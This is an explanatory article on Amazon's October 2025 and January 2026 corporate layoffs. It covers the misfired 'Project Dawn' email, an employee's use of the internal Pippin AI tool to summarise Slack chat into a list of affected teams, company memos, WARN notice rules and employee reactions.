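# The AI-generated list of teams hit by Amazon's January 2026 layoffs, and how employees reacted to the cuts

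## The two rounds of Amazon job cuts, October 2025 to January 2026

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. It announced the second round, of about 16,000 jobs, on 28 January 2026 without naming the affected teams. Employees shared information on Slack, a workplace chat service. One employee ran that day's messages through Pippin, an AI tool Amazon already had for drafting and summarising documents, and posted the resulting list of teams that seemed to be affected.

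Both rounds targeted corporate employees, meaning office staff, not warehouse workers. Amazon employed about 1.57 million people at the end of September 2025, most of them in warehouses, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Prepares to Cut Thousands More Corporate Employees*. Roughly 350,000, a little over a fifth, are corporate employees, though GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, traces that estimate to early 2023, when Amazon last gave a public figure. About 50,000 of them work in the Seattle region, where the company has its main headquarters. The people who lost their jobs in October included senior program managers, principal designers, applied scientists and software engineers, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*.

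Several parts of Amazon come up repeatedly in accounts of the cuts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business, rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. According to CRN, it brought in $33 billion of Amazon's $180 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but most of the operating income, $11.4 billion of $17.4 billion. The retail business runs the shopping website. Prime Video is the film and television streaming service, and the devices unit makes hardware such as the speakers that run Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Human resources is called People Experience and Technology.

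### The October round

In mid-October, about two weeks before the first round, Del Rey (2025) reported in Fortune that Amazon was planning corporate layoffs, and that people inside the company discussed them differently from its usual process for cutting staff it could do without. That same week, Amazon said it would hire 250,000 seasonal workers for its US warehouses and logistics network.

On Monday 27 October 2025, Reuters reported that Amazon would cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, starting the next day, according to three people familiar with the matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the story as *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, say sources* (2025). The sources expected cuts in human resources, devices and services, and operations, among other divisions. Managers of affected teams had training that Monday on how to talk to their staff after the notification emails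 went out. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) reports that Bloomberg's sources named logistics, payments, video games and the cloud unit the same day. Neither news agency presented its list as complete, and the two lists have little in common beyond logistics, if that is what "operations" meant.

On Tuesday 28 October, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles, a little under half the number Reuters had reported. Most affected employees would have 90 days to look for another job inside the company. GeekWire counted 2,303 of the cuts in Washington state, or about one in six. In a memo to staff, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, signalled that the company expected to find more places to cut in 2026.

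The gap between 14,000 and 30,000 seems to have been mostly a matter of timing. Bloomberg's sources, in the story that Transport Topics carried, said that managers could make their cuts in October or wait until the new year. That put one round on each side of the holiday quarter, Amazon's busiest, much as the company had done with its layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. Consistent with this, Galetti wrote in January that many teams had finished their changes in October and others had finished only that month.

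An employee who still had a job in November therefore had reasons to expect a second round and could even guess its size. Subtracting the 14,000 cuts announced in October from the 30,000 Reuters had reported as the target leaves 16,000, the number Amazon announced in January 2026. This would still have been a guess, because Amazon had declined to comment on the target and Reuters had described it as "as many as 30,000", which is an upper limit.

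On Thursday 22 January 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026) reported that two people familiar with the plans expected a second round of roughly the same size as the first, possibly starting the following Tuesday. (A later Reuters story says the report came out on Friday, but the original is datelined the 22nd, and Bloomberg also gives that date.) The two sources said AWS, retail, Prime Video and human resources would lose jobs. They cautioned that the details could change, and the full scope was unclear. Amazon again declined to comment.

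The forecast proved fairly accurate. The round came a day later than the earliest date the sources gave and was about 2,000 jobs larger than October's. The forecast was much less useful to individual employees because it covered such large units. Someone in AWS could learn that layoffs were probably days away, but almost nothing about whether their own team would be affected.

The 90 days that Amazon had given the people it cut in October ran out on Monday 26 January. Some of them were presumably still applying for internal jobs when their former colleagues read that the next round would start that week.

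### The Project Dawn email

Amazon began with its shops on Tuesday 27 January, when it said it would close its Fresh grocery stores and Go markets and convert some of them into branches of Whole Foods, the supermarket chain it owns. It was also dropping Amazon One, a payment system that scans a customer's palm. The company did not say how many people would lose their jobs in the closures.

Amazon had still not confirmed any corporate layoffs when, later that day, some AWS employees received a message about them signed by Colleen Aubrey, AWS's senior vice-president in charge of applied AI solutions. She wrote that "changes like this are hard on everyone" and presented the cuts as carefully considered. She added that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had already been notified.

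That was false. Amazon had not yet informed the people it was about to lay off, Reuters reported in a story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Amazon bungles Wednesday layoff plan with misfired internal email*. An AWS employee in Seattle who believed the sentence and had received no notice would have concluded that their job was safe, even though they could still be laid off.

The message also referred to a separate statement from Galetti. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) noted that no such statement appeared to have gone out by Tuesday evening, and Reuters could not find the blog post on Amazon's website.

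Reuters and Bloomberg both describe the message as an email together with an invitation to a meeting on Wednesday morning. Business Insider's account, excerpted in Briefly's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts*, describes a calendar invitation for 5 a.m. Pacific time that day, with the subject line "Send Project Dawn email". An assistant appears to have sent it on Aubrey's behalf. The subject line looks like a reminder, so the likeliest explanation is that someone put the finished text into a calendar entry for the next morning and invited the intended readers by mistake. This would also explain the false sentence, which Amazon presumably expected to be true by the time anyone read it. Amazon did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

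In Slack messages that Reuters saw, AWS employees who had received the email wrote that the Wednesday meeting disappeared from the schedule almost immediately. Others shared the text in Slack channels, and many read it as confirmation that layoffs were coming, according to Gulf News' *Project Dawn*. Both accounts paraphrase the messages, so they convey little of the tone. Reuters wrote the next day that the email had unsettled thousands of workers, in a story that KSL ran as *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency*.

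Reuters took "Project Dawn" to be Amazon's name for the layoffs, while GeekWire, following Business Insider, called it an internal efficiency initiative. The difference matters little here, because all employees learned about Project Dawn that night was that people would lose their jobs under it.

Until Tuesday's email, staff had only anonymous sources and a hint in Galetti's October memo to suggest a second round of layoffs. The email, sent under a senior executive's name, treated the layoffs as settled and listed three countries where they would happen. It included no figures and no indication of which teams in Aubrey's organisation would lose staff on Wednesday.

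### The announcement and the size of the cuts

Amazon (2026) confirmed the layoffs early on Wednesday 28 January, in a memo from Galetti that it also posted on its website. The cuts would affect "approximately 16,000 roles across Amazon", and most affected US employees would again have 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Galetti attributed the cuts to the same effort to reduce bureaucracy that she had cited in October. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) has a time stamp equivalent to 4:20 a.m. in Seattle, forty minutes before the 5 a.m. time in Aubrey's calendar entry.

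The memo did not describe the 16,000 roles as corporate, but news organisations did, and a spokesperson for Amazon Canada told CTV News that the company's number was a global count of corporate employees. Set against the two workforce figures, the cuts look like this:

| Round | Jobs cut (approx.) | Share of 350,000 corporate employees | Share of all 1.57 million employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
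| January 2026 | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

These percentages depend on the 350,000 figure for Amazon's corporate workforce, which was about three years old by then. CRN rounds the combined share to 9%, and Reuters wrote "nearly 10%". If the corporate workforce were 320,000, for instance, the combined share would be 9.4%. The October round had already reduced the workforce, so if nothing else changed in between, the January round cut about 4.8% of the remaining corporate employees.

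The two rounds together exceeded the 27,000 jobs Amazon had cut between late 2022 and early 2023, until then its biggest layoff in three decades. They brought the total cut under Andy Jassy, chief executive since mid-2021, to at least 57,000 by CRN's count. Later rounds in 2026 were much smaller. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a round of fewer than 1,000 jobs in October, and *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reported another of fewer than 1,000 in December.

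On the morning of 28 January, employees could learn little about the risk to their own teams from the company-wide figure of 4.6%, or about one job in 22. Layoffs rarely fall evenly, and one team can lose most of its members while the team next to it loses nobody.

Amazon gave no breakdown of the cuts and did not specify which divisions they would hit, according to LexisNexis' *Amazon to cut 16,000 jobs worldwide* (2026). The Canadian spokesperson said they could not share figures for individual countries. GeekWire was waiting for a filing with Washington's Employment Security Department, possibly later the same day, that would give the number of cuts in that state.

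Reuters could not establish the full scope of the cuts either. Its information came from employees who said online or by email that they had been affected. They worked in several AWS units, Alexa, Prime Video, devices, advertising and last-mile delivery (taking parcels from a local depot to the door), among other areas. Only some of these units had appeared in the previous week's report. Nobody outside Amazon's management could say how many other units were affected, or which teams within them had lost people. Employees knew the total that morning but had no official list of teams, and the quickest way to find out more was to ask each other on Slack.

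## How an employee used Amazon's Pippin tool to list affected teams

Slack divides a company's conversations into channels, so on 28 January an Amazon employee would mostly have seen messages in the channels they followed. Someone who worked on databases might have read dozens of messages about cuts to database teams and none about Alexa. Large channels had too many messages to read easily. Briefly's *Amazon staff cope with looming layoffs by roasting Jeff Bezos' '2-pizza rule'* reports that, shortly before the cuts, staff were joking about them in a channel with more than 26,000 members. If one in a hundred of those members posted once about the layoffs, there would be more than 260 messages to read.

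### From Slack messages to a published list

Business Insider reviewed some of the internal messages about the layoffs. According to the extracts in Briefly's *An Amazon employee used an AI tool to analyze potential teams affected*, these messages concerned five parts of the company: Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to AI models; Redshift, AWS's data warehouse for analysing large amounts of data; ProServe, AWS's consulting team; the Prime subscription service; and Delivery Experience, which works on last-mile delivery.

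An Amazon employee used Pippin to help list the teams affected by the layoffs. "Used Pippin to help me parse conversations from today," the employee wrote on Slack, according to The Hans India's *Amid Amazon's 16,000 Layoffs*. The tool presumably picked out the names of teams from those conversations. The employee shared the list with colleagues, warned that it "may not be 100 per cent accurate", and told everyone to take care.

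The employee seems to have put the day's messages into Pippin in some form, asked which teams people were writing about, and posted the answer. The words "help me" don't make clear how much of the sorting the employee did by hand, or whether they corrected Pippin's answer before posting it.

Business Insider then published the list, apparently in the same week. It told readers that the list was AI-generated, "appears to be based on internal Slack conversations", and might contain inaccuracies. The word "appears" suggests that its reporters had not seen the exact text entered into Pippin and were relying on the employee's description. They asked Amazon to verify the list and got no response.

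Business Insider also edited the list "for length and clarity", so colleagues on Slack saw a longer and perhaps more detailed version than the public did. Shortening a list of teams means dropping some names or merging them under broader ones, and either change would affect how useful the list looks to an outsider.

### What Pippin is for

Amazon made Pippin for software design and document work, not for tracking layoffs. An Amazon job advertisement, online in June 2026, calls it an "AI-assisted design and planning tool" in which staff plan, write and collaborate as they build software. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* cites an internal document, seen by Business Insider, that describes Pippin as converting ideas into technical designs. The Hans India describes it more broadly as a tool staff commonly use to draft, summarise and review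 documents. The descriptions are compatible, since engineers write technical designs as documents before building from them.

Pippin belongs to StoreGen, a group within Amazon's retail business. Steve Tarcza, who leads StoreGen, said in a talk at AWS's 2025 re:Invent conference that Amazon formed the group in March 2025, after someone asked him whether the company's developers could get features to customers three times as fast. He compared the group to an AI start-up inside Amazon. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

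The employee thought of using Pippin, a document tool, to list the affected teams. Doing so may have taken nothing more technical than an instruction in plain English. The employee did not build Pippin, so descriptions of the episode as a worker inventing an AI layoff tracker are wrong.

It is not surprising that a design tool could do the job. Tarcza said that StoreGen's products typically run on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet, although he was not talking about Pippin in particular. For a language model, turning chat messages into a list of teams is similar to turning rough notes into a design outline, because both involve rearranging loosely organised text under headings.

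The job advertisement also contains a number that is easy to misread. It mentions 384,000 daily users, but these are users of Quip, a document editor that Amazon staff also rely on. Semjonova (2026), in *Salesforce Announces End of Life for Quip*, reports that Quip's owner, Salesforce, is retiring the product and will not renew subscriptions after 1 March 2027. Amazon planned to move Quip's users to Pippin in stages. The advertisement says that Pippin is "about to become" one of the company's most widely used internal platforms, so in January it presumably had far fewer users. (Quip's 384,000 users also outnumber the 350,000 corporate employees in the usual estimate. Either that estimate is too low or some of Quip's users fall outside it.)

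StoreGen has another product, AI Teammate, that sounds better suited to reading Slack. People Matters describes it as analysing chats, documents and tickets (logged requests for work or repairs), and a reader could easily attach that description to Pippin. Tarcza explained in his talk how AI Teammate works:

- It joins a single team and gets the same access to Slack, Quip and the ticketing system as a human member.
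- Connecting software collects new messages and passes them on in batches. If someone writes that they will be away tomorrow and a second later corrects this to today, the system can process both messages together.
- It stores what it has gathered as a running memory of the team's work.
- A language model then assesses whether there is anything useful to do, such as answering a question or drafting a document. In many cases it does nothing further.

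The employee identified the tool as Pippin, and none of the accounts connects AI Teammate with the list. AI Teammate would also have been poorly suited to the task, because it follows a single team, usually of eight to ten people, while the list covered teams in areas ranging from AI models to parcel delivery.

AI Teammate would have made the list easier for readers to check. Tarcza showed it citing the specific Slack message it had used to answer a question about a team's past discussions. With citations like that, a colleague who doubted that Redshift belonged on the list could have opened the message and judged whether its writer was in a position to know. The retellings of the Pippin list mention no citations.

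It is also unclear how the messages reached Pippin. The Hans India writes that the employee used it to scan conversations "across Amazon's Slack channels", which suggests that the software searched Slack by itself. The employee did not claim this in the post. The job advertisement describes a tool for writing and storing documents and does not mention Slack, so the simplest explanation is that the employee copied messages and pasted them in. It is still possible that Pippin was connected to Slack directly.

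How much of the company the list covered would depend on whether the employee pasted text into Pippin or connected it directly to the channels. Pasted text would come only from channels the employee knew about and had time to copy. A direct connection could have drawn on many more, though probably only those the employee was allowed to read.

### The units on the list

Business Insider's edited list survives in the retellings only as a selection of names. Together they give the following units:

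| Unit | What it does | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Offers AI models to AWS customers | Briefly, The Hans India |
| Redshift | AWS's data warehouse | Briefly, The Hans India |
| ProServe | AWS's consulting team | Briefly, The Hans India |
| Prime | Amazon's paid membership | Briefly, The Hans India |
| Delivery | Works on getting parcels to customers | Briefly, The Hans India |
| Various database and networking teams | Cloud databases and networks | Briefly |
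| Alexa | Voice assistant | The Hans India |
| Retail functions | Parts of the shopping business | The Hans India |
| People experience groups | Human resources | The Hans India |

The names in the top five rows may come from Business Insider's sentence about the internal messages it had reviewed, not from the list. That sentence names the same five units, and both retellings give them in the same order. Most likely the five units were also on the list and Business Insider had looked for messages about them to check it, but the retellings alone are not enough to confirm this. The names in the other four rows do not appear in that sentence, so they probably come from the list.

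The list was more specific about the cloud business than the previous week's Reuters report, which had named only AWS as a whole. It was no more precise about other parts of the company, since "retail functions" and "people experience groups" largely correspond to the retail and human resources divisions that Reuters had named.

Even a name like Bedrock is broad. Tarcza said that Amazon's retail developers work in thousands of teams of eight to ten people, which Amazon calls two-pizza teams because two pizzas should feed everyone. If AWS organises its engineers in a similar way, a cloud service would contain many such teams. An engineer who saw Bedrock on the list could tell that people in the service were reporting cuts, but not which team they were on or where they worked. The unedited version may have listed individual teams.

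### Summary, inference and prediction

The Hans India's headline presents the list as an attempt to predict "Who Might Be Next", and its opening paragraphs describe an employee who tried "to forecast where the next cuts might land". Treating the list as a forecast changes the kind of claim it makes and the evidence that would show it to be right or wrong.

Suppose an engineer writes on Slack that she and two colleagues on a Redshift team have just lost their jobs. A **summary** restates this in fewer words, such as "Redshift: three people report losing their jobs." It is good if it matches the messages, even if the engineer was mistaken.

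An **inference** is a conclusion drawn from the messages about a present fact that nobody has stated. If several people mention that a team's weekly meeting has disappeared from the calendar and that its manager is not replying, a reader may infer that the team has lost staff. Amazon's managers could have confirmed or denied this the same day.

A **prediction** is a claim about something that has not happened yet. For example, if someone predicts that Amazon will cut another database team in the spring, nobody can check the claim until then.

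According to the employee, the Pippin list was mainly a summary. The post refers to "conversations from today", when the cuts were already under way. Amazon's memo announcing them referred to "the reductions we are making today". People who wrote on Slack that day could report notices that they or their colleagues had received.

The list probably also contained some inference, because concluding that "Redshift is an affected unit" from "three people in Redshift lost their jobs" goes slightly beyond the messages. It could also have included predictions. If an employee had passed on a rumour that a team would get its notices in the afternoon, Pippin might have listed that team beside others that had already lost people. Outsiders can't rule out that the employee also asked Pippin to guess at later cuts, because the instruction given to Pippin (the prompt) is not public, but nothing in the post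 suggests this.

The misreading may have started with the word "potential" in Business Insider's headline, which refers to "potential teams affected by layoffs". The phrase most likely means that these teams seemed to have been affected, but the reporters could not be sure. A quick reader could also take it to mean that the layoffs in those teams were still to come. Business Insider added to the confusion by writing that Amazon had not revealed where it "plans to make cuts", which sounds like a reference to future layoffs.

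The Hans India went further, reporting that Pippin looked for "patterns and signals" that could point to teams at risk. That description would fit a forecasting system that compared, for example, teams' budgets and hiring with those of teams Amazon had cut before. Nobody has reported that Pippin received such data. The article also contradicts its own headline, because it quotes the employee's sentence about "conversations from today" and explains that the tool was interpreting informal discussions.

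A ProServe consultant who still had a job on Thursday morning should have expected a notice soon if the list was a forecast. If it was a summary, colleagues had reported losing their jobs the day before, and the list gave no particular reason to expect more cuts at ProServe.

The readings also differ for units missing from the list. Staff could take some reassurance from a forecast that left their unit out, but a summary of chat messages may omit a unit only because nobody there had posted in the channels that Pippin's text came from. Establishing whether the reports behind the list were true requires other evidence about the cuts.

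### Reports of a spreadsheet

Two Indian news sites mention a document that might be the same list. Nigam (2026), in *AI took my job*, wrote on 30 January that a spreadsheet of the departments where Amazon had cut staff had been going around. A day later, The Mainstream's *Amazon layoffs spark online outcry as workers link job losses to AI* (2026) reported that a spreadsheet of affected departments had "circulated internally".

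These reports are probably not independent. Right after the spreadsheet, both articles mention the same woman, laid off after about 11 years at Amazon, and then use the same quotation from Nick Plumb, a former employee. The Mainstream may have drawn on Nigam's article, or both may have used an earlier one. The word "internally" appears only in the later version.

Neither article cites a source for the spreadsheet, identifies who made it or names any department in it. Neither mentions Pippin, although both discuss at length whether AI was to blame for the layoffs, which would have made an AI-generated list relevant. The spreadsheet may be the Pippin list, but it is just as possible that employees were filling in a shared table by hand. This evidence is not enough to identify the spreadsheet as the Pippin list or to treat it as a second source confirming that list.

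### What is still unknown about the list

The employee's name, job and division are not public. Colleagues who saw the post could presumably see who wrote it, since Slack normally shows the name on an account. The employee may have worked in the retail business, since StoreGen develops its tools for it, but the most specific names on the list come from AWS.

There is no figure for how many people saw the list on Slack. A post in the channel with more than 26,000 members could have spread widely inside Amazon, but nothing indicates that the employee used that channel. The employee could have posted the list to a group of fifty people, one of whom passed it to Business Insider. After publication, any Amazon employee could find the edited version, including people who had never seen the original warning about the list's accuracy.

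Accounts of the episode also do not report that Amazon took any action over the list, such as correcting or deleting the post or disciplining the employee.

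## What Amazon told its staff and what it left out

Amazon's main statement to staff on 28 January was a memo of about 300 words from Beth Galetti. She did not name any team or division. The only country she mentioned was the United States, in a sentence about help for people who lost their jobs.

### Galetti's memo of 28 January

In the version that Amazon posted on its website, Galetti said the aims of the cuts were "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Layers are levels of management, and ownership is Amazon's term for employees' responsibility for their work and authority to make decisions about it.

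Galetti explained that some teams had not finished their changes in October, which made the January cuts a continuation of the October ones. She did not say which teams had finished, so an employee whose team had lost people in October could have taken only limited comfort from this, since the team could have left some of its cuts for January.

Outside the United States, the 90 days for finding another role at Amazon could be longer or shorter, depending on local requirements. Employees who found nothing, or chose not to look, would get severance pay, help finding a job elsewhere and, where applicable, health insurance. Galetti gave no amounts. She said Amazon would keep hiring in "strategic areas and functions" but didn't name them. In October she had promised that recruiters would give priority to internal candidates. The January memo doesn't repeat the promise, though Amazon may have kept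 the practice.

The important passage for employees who still had jobs comes near the end of the message, where Galetti asked whether this was the start of "a new rhythm" of broad cuts every few months and answered, "That's not our plan." But she added that every team would continue to evaluate its "ownership, speed, and capacity to invent for customers" and "make adjustments as appropriate".

Galetti's assurance applies only to broad rounds at short intervals, and it describes a plan, which can change. Her reservation leaves every team free to cut jobs whenever it sees a reason. The smaller rounds later in 2026 are consistent with both statements. CRN took the passage as official word that no large rounds would follow in the coming months, which is somewhat firmer than what Galetti wrote.

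### How Amazon explained the cuts over time

In a June 2025 memo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had given staff a different reason to expect a smaller company. He wrote that Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, and that he expected it to need fewer people for some existing jobs and more for other kinds. It was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time", he wrote, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years.

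Galetti used AI differently in the October memo, which Amazon also published. To explain why a company that was performing well would cut jobs, she argued that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up. This argument is about speed and doesn't require AI to do any of the work of the people who left. Computer Weekly's *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* (2025) nevertheless presents AI as a key driver of the cuts, which is an understandable reading because Galetti's memo linked to Jassy's from June.

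Two days later, on 30 October, Jassy rejected that reading. He told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and not really financial either, but were about culture. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025) reports his argument that a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with many more people and therefore more layers of management. In his view, the people who do the work then lose control of decisions they should make quickly themselves, and the company slows down.

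Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, contrasted this explanation with the June memo. The two differ but don't contradict each other, because Jassy's June forecast was for "the next few years", and in October he allowed for it by saying "not right now at least".

Jassy returned to the subject of layers in an interview with The Information, a technology and finance publication, the week before the January cuts. *Amazon slashes another 16,000 jobs* (Nickelsburg, 2026), a radio report for NPR, played extracts in which he described a company that held pre-meetings for its pre-meetings, where people had stopped bringing recommendations because they knew the decision would come three meetings later. The report also included Amazon's position that the cuts corrected for over-hiring during the pandemic. The company's headcount roughly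 doubled in five years, from about 800,000 to 1.6 million, but most of those people work in warehouses, so the figure is a poor measure of how many managers had accumulated in the offices.

Galetti's memo of 28 January kept the explanation about layers and, as CRN pointed out, did not mention AI at all.

The explanation about layers probably accounts for only part of the cuts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the October round mostly affected middle managers, which fits that explanation. But CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* reports that more than 600 of the 2,303 people Amazon cut in Washington state that month were software engineers. A company can remove a level of management without laying off the engineers below it, so over-hiring seems a better explanation for those jobs. Andy Challenger, whose firm helps companies and employees deal with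 layoffs, suggested to Nickelsburg that heavy spending on AI is also putting technology companies under pressure to cut elsewhere. He thought it much less clear that AI was already replacing workers.

Since March 2025, New York State's layoff form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that neither Amazon nor any of the 160 or more other companies that filed notices in the following year ticked it. If companies never tick the box, Amazon's blank one is weak evidence about whether automation contributed to its layoffs.

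Jassy did not say where in Amazon the extra layers were, so employees could not have worked out from his comments which teams would lose people.

### The AWS memo

AWS staff received a second memo, from Prasad Kalyanaraman, vice-president of AWS infrastructure, and Colleen Aubrey, whose name had been on the mistakenly sent Project Dawn email. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* quotes from it, and Amazon confirmed to CRN that the memo was genuine. The two executives wrote that notifications to affected colleagues "in our organization" in the United States and Canada "have now been completed".

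This was more useful to an AWS employee in Seattle than anything in Galetti's memo, because anyone there who had still heard nothing could conclude that they were not part of this round. Employees could have drawn the same conclusion from the Project Dawn email, but a day too early. The phrase "our organization" is ambiguous. CRN took it to mean all of AWS, but Kalyanaraman and Aubrey each run a part of AWS and may have meant only those parts.

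In other regions, according to the memo, AWS was following "local processes", which might include time to consult employee representatives and might mean "longer timelines". Some employees there may therefore have had to wait longer than their American colleagues to find out whether they would lose their jobs.

When CRN asked, AWS declined to say how many of its employees had lost their jobs, which roles they held or which business segments they worked in. On 28 January Amazon had also declined to tell Retail Dive how much of the cut fell on its retail operations. Amazon therefore withheld totals for AWS and retail as well as a far more detailed list of teams.

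### What a WARN notice contains

US law requires large employers to disclose some facts about layoffs. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN, an employer with at least 100 staff must generally give 60 days' notice before it closes a site or carries out a mass layoff. Under the detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), a mass layoff normally means that at least 50 people, and at least a third of the staff at a single site, lose their jobs within 30 days. The one-third condition does not apply if the number reaches 500.

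The employer must notify the affected employees or their union, the state and the local government. The notice to the state has to include:

- the name and address of the site, and a company official to contact
- whether the cuts are permanent, and whether the whole site is closing
- the date of the first departures and the schedule for the rest
- the job titles affected, and the number of people in each
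- whether employees have bumping rights, which let a worker take over a colleague's job, usually on grounds of seniority
- any unions that represent the employees

The rules do not require employers to name the team, department or product affected. Employers can give a shorter notice with only the site, a contact, the date of the first layoff and the total number of layoffs, if they make the other details available on request. An employee without a union receives a personal notice, which need not mention anyone else's job.

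WARN notices are organised by workplace. In a letter dated 28 January, Amazon (2026) told Virginia officials that it was closing several sites, including one at 10360 Fairfax Boulevard with about 124 affected employees. Anyone who worked at that address could tell from the letter that the closure affected them. In the corporate cuts, location didn't identify the affected teams, because one office can hold many teams and one team can have members in several cities. Job titles don't identify teams either, since a software development engineer might work on Redshift, Alexa or Prime Video.

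Amazon dated its Washington state filing for the January round 30 January, two days after the announcement. Daily Fly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs* reports that the filing covered nearly 2,200 jobs, including more than 1,400 in Seattle and more than 600 in Bellevue. That is about 14% of the 16,000 job cuts announced. Filings in other states could account for more, but WARN filings do not cover sites abroad. Fewer people may leave than the filing suggests, because employees who accepted another job at Amazon before their leaving date would stay.

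Departures in Washington were due to begin in late April, and 90 days from 28 January is 28 April. The 90 days Galetti offered for finding another job therefore seem to have coincided with the notice period. If so, WARN already required 60 of those days where it applied, and Amazon added 30.

A Washington law passed in 2025 goes further than federal law by requiring employers to include the names of people in affected jobs in their layoff notices, according to the employment law firm Littler. With those names and a staff directory, a colleague could have compiled something close to an official list of teams. But the state posts each notice "without employee information", according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. Littler adds that notices to employees must also contain the names, so some of the people Amazon laid off may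 have received them.

In a letter to Jassy dated 1 December, after the October round of layoffs, US Senator Gallego of Arizona requested a breakdown of the cuts by business unit, job category and state (Gallego, 2025). WARN filings could have supplied some of the job category and state data, but he depended on Amazon for the breakdown by business unit.

### The case for not publishing a list

Galetti gave no reason for leaving out the teams, and CRN reports none from AWS. Any case for leaving them out must be based on what Amazon wrote about earlier layoffs and on inference.

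Amazon had previously said that people who lose their jobs should hear it first from the company, which is one reason not to publish a list of affected teams. In *A note from CEO Andy Jassy about role eliminations*, Jassy promised in November 2022 to speak to them "before making broad public or internal announcements". In *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations*, he repeated in January 2023 that this was the usual practice, but said he was departing from it because an employee had leaked the news. The rule is humane. If Amazon had published a list before dawn on 28 January, a Redshift engineer could have learned from a web page that her team was losing people, hours before anyone spoke to her. But once everyone affected has been told, this is no longer a reason to withhold the list.

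Layoffs take longer in countries where Amazon consults employee representatives. Amazon gave this as one reason, in its 2023 memos and again in the AWS memo, that some people would hear later. It is a plausible inference that consultation was also a reason to withhold team names. If a company has to consult before making a final decision, naming the teams it plans to cut could make the consultation look like a formality. Naming only American teams would not fully avoid the problem, because some of them probably have members abroad.

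Amazon has also said that its teams reach their decisions at different times. Jassy gave this explanation for a second round of layoffs in March 2023, in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on Amazon’s operating plan*, and Galetti gave a similar explanation in January 2026. This suggests that any list published on the day would have been incomplete, and that employees on teams missing from it might have felt safer than they were.

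Privacy is another possible reason, though this one is entirely inferred. In a team of eight to ten people, an entry such as "three jobs cut" would let many outsiders work out who had gone. Amazon may also have kept quiet for commercial reasons, which would not have helped its staff. A customer who read that AWS was cutting the team behind a database might wonder how long AWS would support it.

These arguments are much stronger for small teams than for whole divisions, and Amazon has often named divisions. In July 2026, for example, it confirmed cuts in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, which builds large AI models, but would not say how many (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*).

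| Announcement | Jobs cut | Units Amazon named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | No total given | Devices, Books |
| January 2023 | Just over 18,000 | Mainly Stores and human resources |
| March 2023 | About 9,000 | Mainly AWS, human resources, Advertising and Twitch |
| October 2025 | About 14,000 | None |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 | None |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | AGI |

The March 2023 announcement is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for not naming divisions. Jassy named four units while their managers were still deciding which jobs to cut, and he expected those decisions to take until mid to late April. He wrote that he wanted people to have the information "as soon as possible". By 28 January 2026, Amazon had already chosen many of the people who would leave, and it could have named divisions that day without identifying any individual.

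## What employees said about anxiety, workload and morale

Office staff at Amazon worried about their jobs well before the first round of cuts. When CEO Andy Jassy told them in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, employees criticized his memo on Slack. Reporters saw dozens of messages from three internal channels with thousands of members in total, according to Business Insider's *Amazon employees slam CEO Andy Jassy's memo about AI killing corporate jobs*. One employee wrote that any message from Jassy caused instant "deep dread". Another wrote that there was "nothing more motivating on a Tuesday" than reading that AI would replace you in a few years.

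In many of the messages, employees also argued that if AI makes staff 50% more productive, a company can either produce the same amount with two-thirds of the people or keep everyone and produce 50% more. They thought Amazon had chosen the first option. Some asked whether there would be fewer senior vice-presidents too, since Jassy's top leadership group had only grown. Quartz's *Amazon faces worker backlash over CEO's AI remarks* describes the broader sentiment as critical, though a few employees thought AI could replace middle managers and "no one would notice". People who find a memo unremarkable seldom post about it, so the messages are better evidence of the critics' objections than of their number.

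### The three months between the rounds

The October cuts shocked staff who had assumed that growing revenue protected their jobs. Fintan Palmer, a senior software engineer who got his notice that month, recalls in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the most coveted jobs in America aren’t safe anymore* (2026) that massive cuts at Amazon had been unthinkable six years earlier. Halverson's *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'*, published in The Seattle Times the week after the January announcement, describes the feeling on Amazon's Seattle campus as "less one of surprise than surrender".

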